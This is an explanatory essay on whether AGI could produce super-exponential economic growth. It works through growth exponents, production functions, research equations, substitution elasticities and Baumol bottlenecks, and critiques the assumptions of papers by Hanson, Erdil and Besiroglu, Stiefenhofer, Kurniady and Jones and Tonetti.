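# Super-exponential economic growth from AGI: what the growth models assume

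## Growth rates, production functions and research: the background

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign that the rate is rising, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

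Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Some growth models imply that its arrival would make output grow at an ever-rising rate. In these models, research improves technology, better technology raises output, and higher output lets the economy build more AI to do more research. Anyone who builds or judges such a model has to ask whether faster innovation from AGI can make the growth rate keep rising in a logically consistent model, and which assumptions that result depends on.

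In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) survey the literature and list the very different outcomes that standard theory allows: AI could lower the growth rate, raise it once and permanently (as the Industrial Revolution did), make it rise without limit, or make output infinite within a finite time. They note that infinite output is physically impossible. A real economy could follow the last of these paths only until land, energy or some other scarce input held it back.

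### The growth exponent and the blow-up date

A single equation separates most of these cases. Let X stand for the size of the economy, measured by its output, and suppose that

dX/dt = kX^p

where k is a positive constant. The left side is the amount that the economy adds to its output per year. The power p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, g = kX^(p−1), and everything turns on whether that expression rises or falls as X gets bigger.

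At p = 1 the size of the economy drops out and the growth rate stays at k for ever. This is exponential growth. Below 1, output goes on rising but by a dwindling percentage. Above 1, each increase in output raises the growth rate, and growth is super-exponential: it eventually overtakes every exponential, however fast. In this equation any p above 1 also produces a singularity, a finite date at which output becomes infinite. (Other equations give a growth rate that rises for ever without any such date, for instance when the rate itself grows by a fixed percentage a year.)

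The date follows in a few lines. Since g is proportional to X^(p−1), a 1% rise in X raises g by (p−1)%, near enough. X rises at rate g, so g rises at rate (p−1)g, which means dg/dt = (p−1)g². It is easier to track the reciprocal 1/g, because that falls by the same amount, p−1, every year. It starts at 1/g0, where g0 is today's growth rate, and reaches zero after

t* = 1/((p−1)g0)

years. When 1/g hits zero the growth rate is infinite, and so is output, which follows X0(1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)) on the way there. The constant k has dropped out. Today's growth rate and the exponent are enough to fix the date.

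If g0 = 3% and p = 1.5, the singularity comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Growth rises slowly at first, taking 33 years to reach 6%, by which time output has quadrupled. It reaches 12% after 50 years and 30% after 60, when output is 100 times today's. Output becomes infinite less than seven years later.

The result is very sensitive to p, as the same calculation with other exponents shows.

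| Growth exponent p | Years to the singularity | Years until growth reaches 30% | Output at that point, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 333 | 300 | 10 billion |
| 1.25 | 133 | 120 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 33 | 30 | 10 |

All of these paths are super-exponential. But an economy with p = 1.1 would have to reach ten billion times today's output before it grew at 30% a year, and it would very probably hit a physical limit long before that. Proving that p exceeds 1 in some model is therefore not enough to forecast dramatic growth, which also depends on how far p is above 1.

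### Fast growth and accelerating growth

The 30% mark in the table comes from Davidson, who defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the rate of roughly 3% when he wrote. The threshold measures how fast output grows, not whether growth is accelerating. An economy that grows by a steady 30% a year is growing only exponentially, even though its output doubles in about 2.6 years, a pace no economy on record has sustained. (The figure assumes annual compounding. If 30% is the instantaneous rate, as in the equations above, the doubling time is 2.3 years.) Growth in the economy with p = 1.5 accelerates from the start but stays below the threshold for sixty years.

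Growth can be explosive in Davidson's sense without being super-exponential, as in a model by the economist Robin Hanson that Trammell and Korinek describe. When machines that can do human work become cheap enough to build, growth in the model jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year. It then stays at 45% because the supply of land is fixed and the machines improve at a steady rate.

Authors define explosive growth differently. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, uses "explosive growth" to mean a rising growth rate, whatever its level, while Trammell and Korinek call any unbounded acceleration a "growth explosion". Readers need to know which of the two meanings an author intends before comparing results.

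### Production functions and returns to scale

The equation dX/dt = kX^p describes a path without explaining it. To get an exponent out of economics, a modeller needs a production function, a rule that gives total output for any quantities of inputs. The most common one in this literature is the Cobb-Douglas function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted to American data in 1928. With ideas added, it reads

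Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the stock of ideas about how to produce things. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. If competition makes firms pay for each unit of an input what an extra unit would add to output, α is also the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek say this share is roughly constant in developed countries, at about one third.

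The exponents on capital and labour add up to 1, so doubling both doubles output, a property known as constant returns to scale. If α = 0.4, doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Raising output by another 32% requires doubling capital again, which takes twice as much new capital as the first doubling.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains why capital and labour have constant returns, and why returns increase once ideas count as an input too. It uses a thought experiment that goes back to the economist Paul Romer. Building a second, identical factory beside the first, with the same machines and number of workers, doubles both the physical inputs and the output. The second factory needs no new blueprint, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. If the blueprint also improves, output more than doubles. Physical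 inputs and ideas together therefore have increasing returns, and σ measures how strongly they increase. Doubling K, L and A multiplies output by 2^(1+σ).

Nobody can count ideas directly, so statisticians measure how fast output grows, subtract the part that growth in capital and labour explains, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity, or TFP. In the notation above, TFP is A^σ. If output and capital both grow by 3% a year and labour by 1%, then with α = 0.4, capital accounts for 1.2 points of output growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.2 points for TFP. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it also includes every error in the other measurements.

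There is an older doubt about whether one formula can represent the production of an entire economy. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, the 1957 paper that made such calculations standard, Solow wrote that it takes more than the usual "willing suspension of disbelief" to discuss these functions seriously. He used one anyway because some long-run questions can hardly be studied without it. Models of AGI and growth use these functions for the same convenience and are open to the same doubt.

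### Why saving alone cannot sustain growth

Suppose that an economy saves a fixed fraction s of its output and turns it into new capital, so that dK/dt = sY. More capital gives more output, more output gives more saving, and saving gives more capital. This is a feedback loop, and it might seem able to drive growth for ever. With a fixed labour force and no new ideas, it cannot. Putting the Cobb-Douglas function into the saving equation gives

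dK/dt = (constant) × K^α

which is the growth equation again, with capital as X and α as the exponent. Since α is below 1, growth fades. At α = 0.4 each doubling of capital cuts capital's growth rate by about a third. If machines also wear out, capital eventually stops growing altogether, because replacing old machines uses up all the saving.

Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) models an economy whose labour force grows at a constant rate n. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output eventually grows at n whatever the saving rate, so output per worker levels off. With α = 0.4, doubling the saving rate raises long-run output per worker by about 59% but leaves its eventual growth rate at zero.

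The result depends on the shape of the production function. Solow also tried one in which capital replaces labour more easily than in the Cobb-Douglas case. With that function, a high enough saving rate lets capital and output grow faster than the labour force forever. This exception is one of the ways AI enters growth models.

Under Cobb-Douglas, lasting growth in output per worker has to come from ideas. Capital then magnifies what ideas contribute. When ideas improve, output rises, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the capital raises output again. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate, and solving for that rate gives n + σg_A/(1−α), where g_A is the growth rate of ideas. With σ = 1 and α = 0.4, a 1% improvement in ideas ends up raising output by 1.67%. (Readers who check this against Solow's paper will find a lower rate for output in print. His own saving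 equation requires output to keep pace with capital, so the printed figure looks like a slip.)

### Research as the source of ideas

Solow took the improvement of technology as given. For a question about AI and innovation that will not do, since the pace of innovation is the very thing that AI might change. The usual starting point is the research equation of Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In general form it reads

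dA/dt = δS^λ A^φ

S is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many new ideas, because some of them do the same work. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, existing ideas help, as the microscope helps biologists, and if φ is negative, the easy discoveries have already been made and each new one takes more work.

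With a fixed number of researchers, this is the same growth equation, with ideas as X and φ as the exponent. If φ is greater than 1, a constant number of researchers is enough for a singularity. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with φ = 2. If technology takes one period to double, the second doubling takes half a period and the third a quarter, so infinitely many doublings are complete by the end of the second period. The growth rate in their example starts at 0.5 per period, so the formula for t* also gives 1/((2−1) × 0.5) = 2.

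The number of researchers has grown enormously over the past century, while productivity growth has stayed level or slowed. Several well-known models of the early 1990s assumed φ = 1, which implies that productivity growth should have accelerated as the number of researchers grew. Because it did not, Jones proposed a value below 1.

What pace can research then sustain? Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δS^λ A^(φ−1). For this to stay constant, the rise in S^λ has to cancel exactly the drag from a growing A. If the number of researchers grows with the population at rate n, that requires λn = (1−φ)g_A, or

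g_A = λn/(1−φ)

The growth path is stable, because growth slows when the stock of ideas is above the path and new ideas are harder to find, and speeds up when the stock is below it. The formula for long-run growth includes neither the saving rate nor the share of people who work in research, so a country that moves more people into research gets richer but does not grow faster in the long run. If the population stops growing, the long-run growth rate is zero.

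This last implication does not fit recent growth. With λ = 1, 1−φ = 3.1 and population growth of 1% a year, ideas grow by 0.32% a year and output per person (at σ = 1 and α = 0.4) by 0.54%, far below the 2% that rich countries have achieved. In his 2021 paper, Jones argues that the United States has not been on its steady path. He attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to longer schooling, better use of people's talents and a rising share of the workforce in research. None of those gains can continue indefinitely. If he is right, growth should slow unless something makes up for the slower increase in the number of researchers.

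Notation varies between papers. Jones in 2021, and Trammell and Korinek in the later version of their survey, write β for 1−φ. In models of task automation, β means something quite different.

### The test for lasting growth, and a running example

Capital, ideas and, in Jones's model, population may each drive growth. They differ in how far they are accumulable, meaning that the economy can turn output into more of them. Machines and computing hardware are accumulable, and AI workers would be too if AGI arrives. Ideas are accumulable to the extent that output can fund research. Human labour is not accumulable today, because richer societies do not have more children. Davidson argues that it was until the late nineteenth century, because more output then led to more people.

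If an economy doubles all its accumulable inputs while everything else stays fixed, it must add twice as much of them each year to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If the doubled inputs produce less than twice as many new ones, the growth rate falls, and it falls again with the next doubling. If they produce exactly twice as many, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If they produce more than twice as many, the growth rate rises. In the equation dX/dt = kX^p, doubling X multiplies its production by 2^p, so these three cases correspond to p < 1, p = 1 and p > 1.

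With several inputs the test needs care, because each has its own production equation. An economy with fixed numbers shows how it can go wrong, and can serve as the running example for what follows: α = 0.4, σ = 1, λ = 1, 1−φ = 3.1, and a fixed population with a fixed number of researchers. The value of α is a choice, slightly above the historical one third and so slightly generous to growth through capital. The 3.1 is an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues from American data, which measure ideas by TFP; setting σ = 1 keeps A and TFP the same thing. Written out, the example is

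Y = A K^0.4 L^0.6

dK/dt = sY

dA/dt = δS A^(−2.1)

If capital and ideas both double, output, and with it the production of new capital, rises by a factor of 2^1.4, or 2.6. These increasing returns would by themselves suggest accelerating growth. But the same researchers, working with technology twice as advanced, produce new ideas at only 2^(−2.1), or 23%, of the former pace. That pace would have to double to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Since capital cannot grow faster than ideas for long, growth in the whole economy fades.

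*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), states the general condition in terms of the strength of the full loop from technology to output to capital and back to technology. If the loop is too weak, output grows only as a power of time and its growth rate falls towards zero. At one exact strength, growth is exponential, and above that strength, output heads towards a singularity. The running example lacks the link from capital back to technology, because research effort consists of people, whose number does not respond to output.

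In the long run, output in the example still grows roughly as t^1.2, where t is the number of years elapsed. Its growth rate is therefore about 1.2/t, or 1.2% a year after 100 years and 0.6% after 200. This is the baseline without AGI, so any acceleration in a later version of this economy must come from the assumptions about AI that a modeller adds.

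## Putting AI into the production function

Growth fades in the running example because the economy cannot use its output to add more people. Modellers add AI to such an economy in four main ways. AI can raise productivity A, enter as a new factor alongside the existing ones, add to the number of workers, or take over a growing share of tasks. The choice largely determines the result because it determines whether the economy can use its output to get more of every input. All four assume that people still do the research. Adding AI researchers is a separate assumption with its own effects.

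### AI as higher productivity

The simplest method keeps Y = A K^0.4 L^0.6 and lets AI raise A. If AI doubles productivity once, output doubles immediately, the extra saving builds more capital, and in the long run output is 3.2 times what it would have been. Growth is faster during the transition and then drops back. If AI instead permanently raises the growth of A from 1% to 2% a year, output growth rises from 1.67% to 3.33% and stays there. Output growth keeps rising only if the growth of A keeps rising, which the modeller has to assume because the production function only magnifies growth in A.

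Some models let AI improve capital alone. With a Cobb-Douglas function this changes little, since doubling the quality of machines has the same effect as doubling their number, and raises output by 32%. Trammell and Korinek show that if capital replaces labour less easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes, labour becomes the bottleneck. Better machines then add less and less to output, and the share of income paid as wages approaches 100%. They point out that the labour share has instead fallen in recent decades, especially in the industries that automated most.

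### AGI labour and AGI capital as extra factors

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, gives AGI two factors of its own:

Q = A L^α L_AGI^β K^γ K_AGI^δ

Q is output, L is human labour and K is the capital that people own. L_AGI is autonomous systems in roles that people used to fill, and K_AGI is autonomous assets that raise productivity and manage investment. The exponents follow Stiefenhofer's notation. His α is the exponent on human labour, whereas the α in the running example is the exponent on capital, and his β is unrelated to research tasks.

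Because the function multiplies its inputs, output Q is zero whenever human labour L is zero, however much AGI there is. This makes human labour essential by assumption. It makes AGI labour essential too, so taken literally, the function gives zero output for every economy that has existed so far. Each input also has diminishing returns on its own. If AGI labour has an exponent of 0.3, doubling it multiplies output by 2^0.3, a gain of only 23%.

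Suppose that the four exponents add up to 1, as the argument about the duplicate factory requires, and that human labour has 0.3 of the total. The other three inputs are accumulable and share the remaining 0.7. If the economy expands them together, as a bundle X, then

dX/dt = (constant) × X^0.7

and growth fades, because the growth exponent is below 1. Doubling all the machines and all the AGI raises output by 62%, when lasting growth would need 100%. Without progress in A, output ends up growing as t^2.3, or by about 2.3% a year after a century. If A grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1/0.3, or 3.3%, and the rate stays there. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put the general point well: what limits growth may be whatever is essential and hard to improve.

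A modeller can get a singularity by choosing larger exponents. Stiefenhofer does not require his to add up to 1, and if β, γ and δ alone added up to 1.1, the model would have a singularity. But then adding an exact copy of the economy, with its own people, machines and AGI, would more than double total output without any new ideas. A modeller who chooses such exponents should justify them.

If each input earns what it adds to output, AGI's share of income in this function is fixed at (β+δ)/(α+β+γ+δ), whether the economy has ten AGI workers or ten billion. The human wage is αQ/L, which rises with every AGI worker added. Stiefenhofer calls AGI's share a "power shift" and describes AGI as gradually taking over from people, but that could happen only if the exponents changed, and nothing in the function changes them.

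His other functions also don't match the text. With fixed proportions, the scarcest input sets output, so extra AGI adds nothing once people are the scarcest input. *The Future of Work and Capital* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) uses a more flexible function in which the ease of substitution can vary. The paper suggests that AGI capital improves itself and may have "super-linear returns", but in the function, doubling all four inputs exactly doubles output, and AGI capital alone never has increasing returns. The paper also concludes that wages fall to zero as AGI capital accumulates. But its approximation for the wage contains AGI capital raised to a positive power, unless AGI is a perfect substitute for people, so wages should rise even while labour's share of income shrinks.

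### AI workers who can replace people

The picture changes if AI workers add to human workers:

Y = A K^α (H + R)^(1−α)

H is the number of people and R the number of AI workers, counted in human equivalents. Because H and R are added, production can continue without people. This assumes that one AI worker can do everything one human worker does, including physical work, which is more than AGI as defined here requires. It also assumes that output can be used to buy AI workers at some price c each.

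Once AI workers far outnumber people, H hardly matters. Let V be the total value of machines and AI workers together. The most productive split puts a fraction α of it into machines and the rest into AI workers, so that K = αV and R = (1−α)V/c. The exponents add up to 1, and output becomes

Y = BV, where B = A α^α ((1−α)/c)^(1−α)

Doubling V doubles both output and saving, so the growth exponent is exactly 1. With A and c fixed, the economy grows at the rate sB minus depreciation. This rate may be much higher than today's, but it does not rise over time.

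If A rises by 1% a year, so do B and the growth rate. Growth of 10% a year becomes 20% after 69 years and 40% after another 69. Economists call this double-exponential growth. It has no singularity, because the rate of progress in A does not depend on output.

Even slowing progress in technology (A) is enough to make output growth accelerate. Suppose the running example, with its fixed number of researchers, now includes AI workers, and that technology improves by 1% a year at first while output grows by 10%. A century later, technology is 58% better and output is growing by about 16% a year. This meets the definition of super-exponential growth, but output would have multiplied about 600,000 times. Steady growth of 10% would have multiplied it 22,000 times, so physical limits would matter on either path and the acceleration makes little difference.

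Growth is the product of B and the saving rate, so the saving rate matters as much as B. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2012 model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which young workers save half their wages and the old spend everything they own. In the model, better robots lower wages, so the young save less and output ends up lower than before. Trammell and Korinek also report the counterargument that people who live on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live on capital, so shifting income towards capital should raise saving.

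### Hanson's jump in the growth rate

Robin Hanson was early to work out what perfect substitutes would do to growth. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes machines that at first complement human labour, so that wages rise, and later replace it, so that wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Trammell and Korinek give a simplified version:

Y = E^a N^b W^(1−a−b)

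E is equipment, N is labour (people and robots together) and W is land, which is fixed. The effective capital that a unit of saved output buys grows at rate m per year. The economy can use this capital as equipment or as robots.

Robots are possible from the start, but for a long time nobody builds any because equipment is scarce and capital earns more as equipment. As equipment accumulates, each extra piece adds less and human wages rise, until a robot earns as much as another machine. From then on the economy builds both, and its growth rate jumps from m × a/(1−a) to m × (a+b)/(1−a−b). The jump comes from a change in relative prices, since the technical ability of robots does not change at that moment.

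With a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and m = 2%, growth rises from 0.9% to 18% a year. The new rate depends heavily on the exponent on land, here 0.1. At 0.2 it would be 8%, and at 0.05 it would be 38%. At zero the formula divides by zero because there is no steady rate. The model then becomes the AI-worker economy with rising productivity, and growth accelerates without end. If progress improves equipment but not robots, growth reaches only 6%, and wages level off instead of falling towards zero.

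Hanson's own model is somewhat more realistic than this one. He assumes that the productivity of capital doubles every two years, a cautious version of the trend in computing, and growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year. Output then doubles in under two years instead of every sixteen or seventeen. The simplified formulas explain why growth jumps, but under the same assumption they match his estimates only if land has an exponent of about 0.43, which is far too large.

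Hanson's model takes the rate of technological progress as given. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, an email to a reader of the first draft, Hanson (1998) explains that growth rates vary more easily in models that include research, and that economists agree less on how to build such models. Leaving research out makes his result conservative, but it also means that the doubling every two years is an input. If that pace did not last, the 45% figure would be lower.

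### The price of a digital worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put dollar figures on the same mechanism. They hold technology fixed and ask how cheap an AI worker has to be for output to grow by 30% a year. Their function is Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3, where L now includes AI workers. (They call the 0.7 α, so their α is labour's exponent.)

They get A from the American economy of 2019: output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital give A ≈ 2,337. The best policy puts 70% of investment into AI workers and 30% into other capital. Ignoring wear and tear, the long-run growth rate is then

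g ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

with s the saving rate and c the dollar cost of one AI worker. For c they combine an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second with the price of a leading AI chip in 2023, and arrive at $15,000. With a saving rate of 20%, that gives growth of 30% a year. The rate is constant, since technology and prices are fixed. It is explosive growth without being super-exponential, and it applies only once AI workers dominate the workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most 100 million of them.

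The growth rate depends heavily on c. If the brain needs 10^16 operations a second, a high-end estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is 6%. Physical work also needs robots. Erdil and Besiroglu quote roughly $100,000 for an industrial robot, and at that price one robot per AI worker would lower growth to about 7%. Each halving of c multiplies the growth rate by 1.6, and they cite a halving time of about two and a half years for hardware prices. If prices kept falling at that pace, growth would accelerate even with A fixed, though the fall in prices would again be an assumption from outside the model.

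Erdil and Besiroglu's treatment of depreciation is harder to accept. They assume it is far below 30% a year, but they derive the $15,000 from a chip that lasts three years and so loses about a third of its value each year. Because labour's exponent is 0.7, this loss alone lowers the growth rate by about 23 percentage points. They do consider depreciation of around 30%, and reply that a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore explosive growth.

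The paper also seems to use the wrong price for an AI worker. The chip costs $30,000, uses $30,000 of electricity over its three-year life, and does the work of 1.6 brains at 40% utilisation. That comes to about $12,500 per worker per year, close to the paper's figure. However, the growth equation should use the cost of adding a worker for the whole life of the chip, which is about $37,500 on the same inputs. Growth before depreciation then falls to 16%, which is less than the rate at which the chips wear out, so with 20% saving the economy could not grow this way at all at 2023 prices. It could reach 30% growth if AI workers cost about $6,600 each, which would take about six years at the cited rate of price decline. The correction therefore delays explosive growth in this model but does not rule it out.

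Delays in investment also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu test a version of the model in which actual investment catches up with saving only gradually, and they call the effect minor. But in their worked example, growth falls to about 62% of its original rate, which would reduce 30% growth to about 19%.

### AI that takes over tasks

The economist Joseph Zeira proposed a different picture in 1998, and most later work on automation builds on it. Output depends on many tasks. Capital can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if capital does a fraction α of the tasks and spreads evenly over them, while labour spreads evenly over the others, total output is

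Y = (constant) × A K^α L^(1−α)

This is the familiar function, but α is now the share of tasks that capital performs, and AI raises that share. Firms automate a task only if there is more capital for each automatable task than labour for each remaining one. Otherwise people are cheaper, and firms leave the task to them even if it could be automated.

With α at 0.4 and productivity growth of 1% a year, output grows by 1.67% a year. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks, α rises to 0.7 and growth doubles to 3.33%. With α at 0.9, growth is 10%. Each increase in α raises the growth rate once, and growth then stays at the new rate as long as people keep any fixed share of the tasks. Human labour is still essential, as it is in Stiefenhofer's function. The two functions are equivalent for long-run growth because only the exponent on human labour matters in both.

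If α reaches 1, labour drops out of the production function and output is again proportional to capital. Full automation of tasks therefore gives the same result as perfect substitution between workers. Before that point, the growth rate rises with α because of the path the modeller chose for α, so the rise is not a discovery about AI. Here are all the cases side by side, with a fixed population.

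| How AI enters | Output function | Growth if productivity stays fixed | Growth if productivity rises 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off rise in productivity | A K^0.4 L^0.6 | Fades towards zero | Returns to 1.67% |
| Extra factors, with 0.3 left for people | A L^0.3 X^0.7 | Fades towards zero | 3.33%, steady |
| Capital does 70% of tasks | A K^0.7 L^0.3 | Fades towards zero | 3.33%, steady |
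| AI workers as perfect substitutes | A K^0.4 (H+R)^0.6 | Steady at sB, less depreciation | Growth rate itself rises |

Steady progress leads to accelerating growth only in the last row, which also has the strongest assumption about what AI can do.

### Two papers with an AGI term

Other models include a variable for AGI, with an assigned value or a special exponent. It is worth checking what this variable measures.

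*Gauging Growth* (Gondauri, Noniashvili and colleagues, 2023) writes output as Y = A K^α (L × AGI)^(1−α) and calculates the level of AGI in the United States from historical GDP, capital, labour and total factor productivity (TFP). Since TFP is already the part of output that capital and labour don't explain, solving the equation correctly gives AGI = 1 in every year. AGI varies in the paper only because the formula used to calculate it does not follow from the equation and, presumably, because TFP is measured as an index. Another equation defines workforce productivity as L × AGI + (1 − AGI) × L, which simplifies to L whatever the value of AGI.

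The paper then regresses the logarithms of this variable and GDP, and reports a correlation of 85% and a coefficient of 12.5%. The correlation is expected, because GDP was used to calculate AGI. The paper interprets the coefficient in two different ways. According to the abstract, 1% more GDP requires 12.5% more AGI, but the results section describes a 12.5% change in the dependent variable for each extra unit of the other. The model has no equation in which output funds more AGI, so it has no bearing on accelerating growth.

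Kurniady (2025), in *Total Output of the Future*, a theoretical working paper without peer review, is more ambitious. It multiplies an otherwise standard production function by a term for self-learning AI:

(S × D)^θ, where θ = θ0 + ρ log(S × D)

S is the stock of self-learning systems in use, and D is the data available to them. Self-learning here means that a system keeps improving itself, as the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero do. The paper excludes ChatGPT and Claude because they do not update their knowledge after release. S is therefore not a measure of AGI, since it includes narrow game-playing programs but leaves out much more general chatbots.

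Unusually, the exponent on S × D rises with S × D itself. Taking logarithms, and writing w for log(S × D), turns the term into θ0w + ρw². Suppose S × D starts at 1 and grows by 10% a year, with θ0 = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01. The term then adds 1 percentage point to growth at the start, 2 points after fifty years and 3 after a hundred. Growth accelerates even though the inputs grow at a constant rate, and it would not do so without the squared term. Kurniady defends the logarithm with the finding that each doubling of data or computing power improves AI by a roughly constant step. That finding would support a capability that rises with w, but it gives no reason to use this capability as an exponent in the production function.

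The paper also proves that its model has no singularity, but the proof holds only because it assumes that S and D grow at bounded rates, which leaves out reinvestment. S depends on AI-specific capital, and in a growth model output is meant to pay for capital. If a fixed share of output goes into AI capital, the squared term makes that capital grow faster the more of it there is, without limit, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

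### A test for assumed acceleration

A two-step test distinguishes acceleration that a model derives from acceleration that it assumes. The first step is to hold every exponent constant and let all inputs set outside the model grow at a constant rate. If the growth rate of output no longer rises, the acceleration came from those inputs or from a changing exponent. If it still rises, the second step is to remove the link through which output funds more AI, which should stop the acceleration if the model derives it.

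Kurniady's model fails at the first step, because growth stops accelerating when θ is held constant. A task model in which α rises along a chosen path fails for the same reason. *Gauging Growth* has no feedback from output to remove. The model with AI workers passes, because output accelerates when productivity rises by a steady 1% a year, and growth settles back to 1.67% if the number of AI workers no longer depends on output.

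An assumed acceleration can still be correct. If a modeller has good data on how fast AI is taking over tasks, a rising α is a reasonable input. But the forecast is then only as good as that data, because the growth equations add no evidence that the acceleration will happen.

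## Setting how far AI can replace human labour

Output can grow in step with investment if AI workers replace people completely, but growth fades if people remain essential, unless productivity keeps rising. A modeller can represent cases in between by setting the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Small changes in ε can raise the ceiling on output from twice today's level to several hundred times, or remove it.

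### The CES function and its ceiling

The usual tool is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. With equal weights on AI input R and human labour H, it reads

Y = [½R^((ε−1)/ε) + ½H^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

If people become 1% more expensive relative to AI, firms raise the ratio of AI to people by ε%. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function assumes that ε is the same at every mix of the two. When ε = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. As ε approaches zero, firms need AI and people in fixed proportions, and as ε approaches infinity, either can replace the other at a constant rate.

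Suppose that R and H both start at 1, so that output is 1 as well. Then hold human labour fixed and let AI grow without limit. If ε is below 1, the exponent (ε−1)/ε is negative, so the AI term shrinks to zero as R grows. Only the human term is left, and output approaches

(½)^(ε/(ε−1)) = 2^(ε/(1−ε))

When ε is 0.5, the exponent ε/(1−ε) is 1 and output can at most double. When ε is 0.8, the exponent is 4 and output can grow at most 16-fold. When ε is 0.9, the exponent is 9 and the limit is 512-fold. When ε is 1, output has no ceiling, but each doubling requires quadrupling the amount of AI. When ε is above 1, output eventually rises in proportion to AI.

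The ceiling can be a long way off, as the same function shows for finite amounts of AI.

| ε | Output with 10 times the AI | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

With ten times the AI, output at ε = 0.9 is only 7% lower than at ε = 1. With a million times the AI, it is 91% lower. The two values would therefore be hard to distinguish using data from an economy where AI has grown tenfold, even though output has a ceiling at ε = 0.9 and none at ε = 1. A modeller who picks a value near 1 should report results for values both below and above 1.

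The ceiling holds for a given technology and a given number of people. If the mix of AI and people replaces labour in the running example, output per unit of technology still at most doubles at ε = 0.5, once capital has adjusted. But if A grows by 1% a year, the ceiling rises by 1.67% a year. An elasticity below 1 limits how much an economy can gain by adding more AI, but does not determine how fast technology improves.

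Even without a ceiling, growth may not accelerate. If technology is fixed, ε is above 1 and saving is high enough, growth settles at a constant rate, as in the exception Solow found in 1956.

### Baumol's cost disease

The ceiling appears because the scarce input receives a growing share of income. The economist William Baumol described this mechanism, now called "cost disease", in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in some activities, their products become cheap. If people cannot easily replace other products with the cheap ones, spending shifts to the activities whose productivity has not improved. For example, televisions have become cheap, and child care now takes up more of household budgets.

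In a competitive economy, an input's contribution to growth is its own growth rate times its share of income. Suppose AI input grows by 30% a year, the number of people stays fixed, and AI earns half of all income at first. AI then initially adds 15 percentage points to growth. If ε = 0.5, AI's share of income falls to 9% by the time AI input has grown tenfold, and its contribution falls to 2.7 points. After a hundredfold increase, the share is 1% and the contribution is 0.3 points. If ε = 2, the share rises to 76% after a tenfold increase and 91% after a hundredfold increase, and the contribution approaches 30 points as AI input keeps growing.

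Readers can therefore check a model by looking at which way income shares move. If AI becomes abundant in a simulation and its share of income falls, the modeller has assumed an elasticity below 1, however they describe it.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed recent version of the bottleneck argument, though the paper is preliminary and its numbers may change. In its model, production needs a full range of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Each task is a "weak link", meaning that even unlimited output of all the others cannot make up for a shortage of that one.

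Their formula generalises the ceiling. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share s of income, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Setting s = ½ gives the ceiling above. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at ε = 0.5 and by less than 1% at ε = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume a share of one third for all cognitive work, which raises the gain to about 19% at ε = 0.3 (they report 18%), 50% at 0.5 and 240% at 0.75. These last three figures apply directly to AGI if AGI means AI that does all cognitive work while people still do the physical work.

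Under the formula, the ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. At ε = 0.3, infinite productivity in tasks worth 90% of income multiplies output by 2.7, while infinite productivity in tasks worth 99% multiplies it by 7. At 100% there is no ceiling. A forecast therefore depends on separate assumptions about how well tasks replace one another and what share of them AI can eventually do.

Jones and Tonetti support their model with American history. By their measure, machines did 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. They estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after that year. In their account, the main gain from automation comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which have improved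 at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

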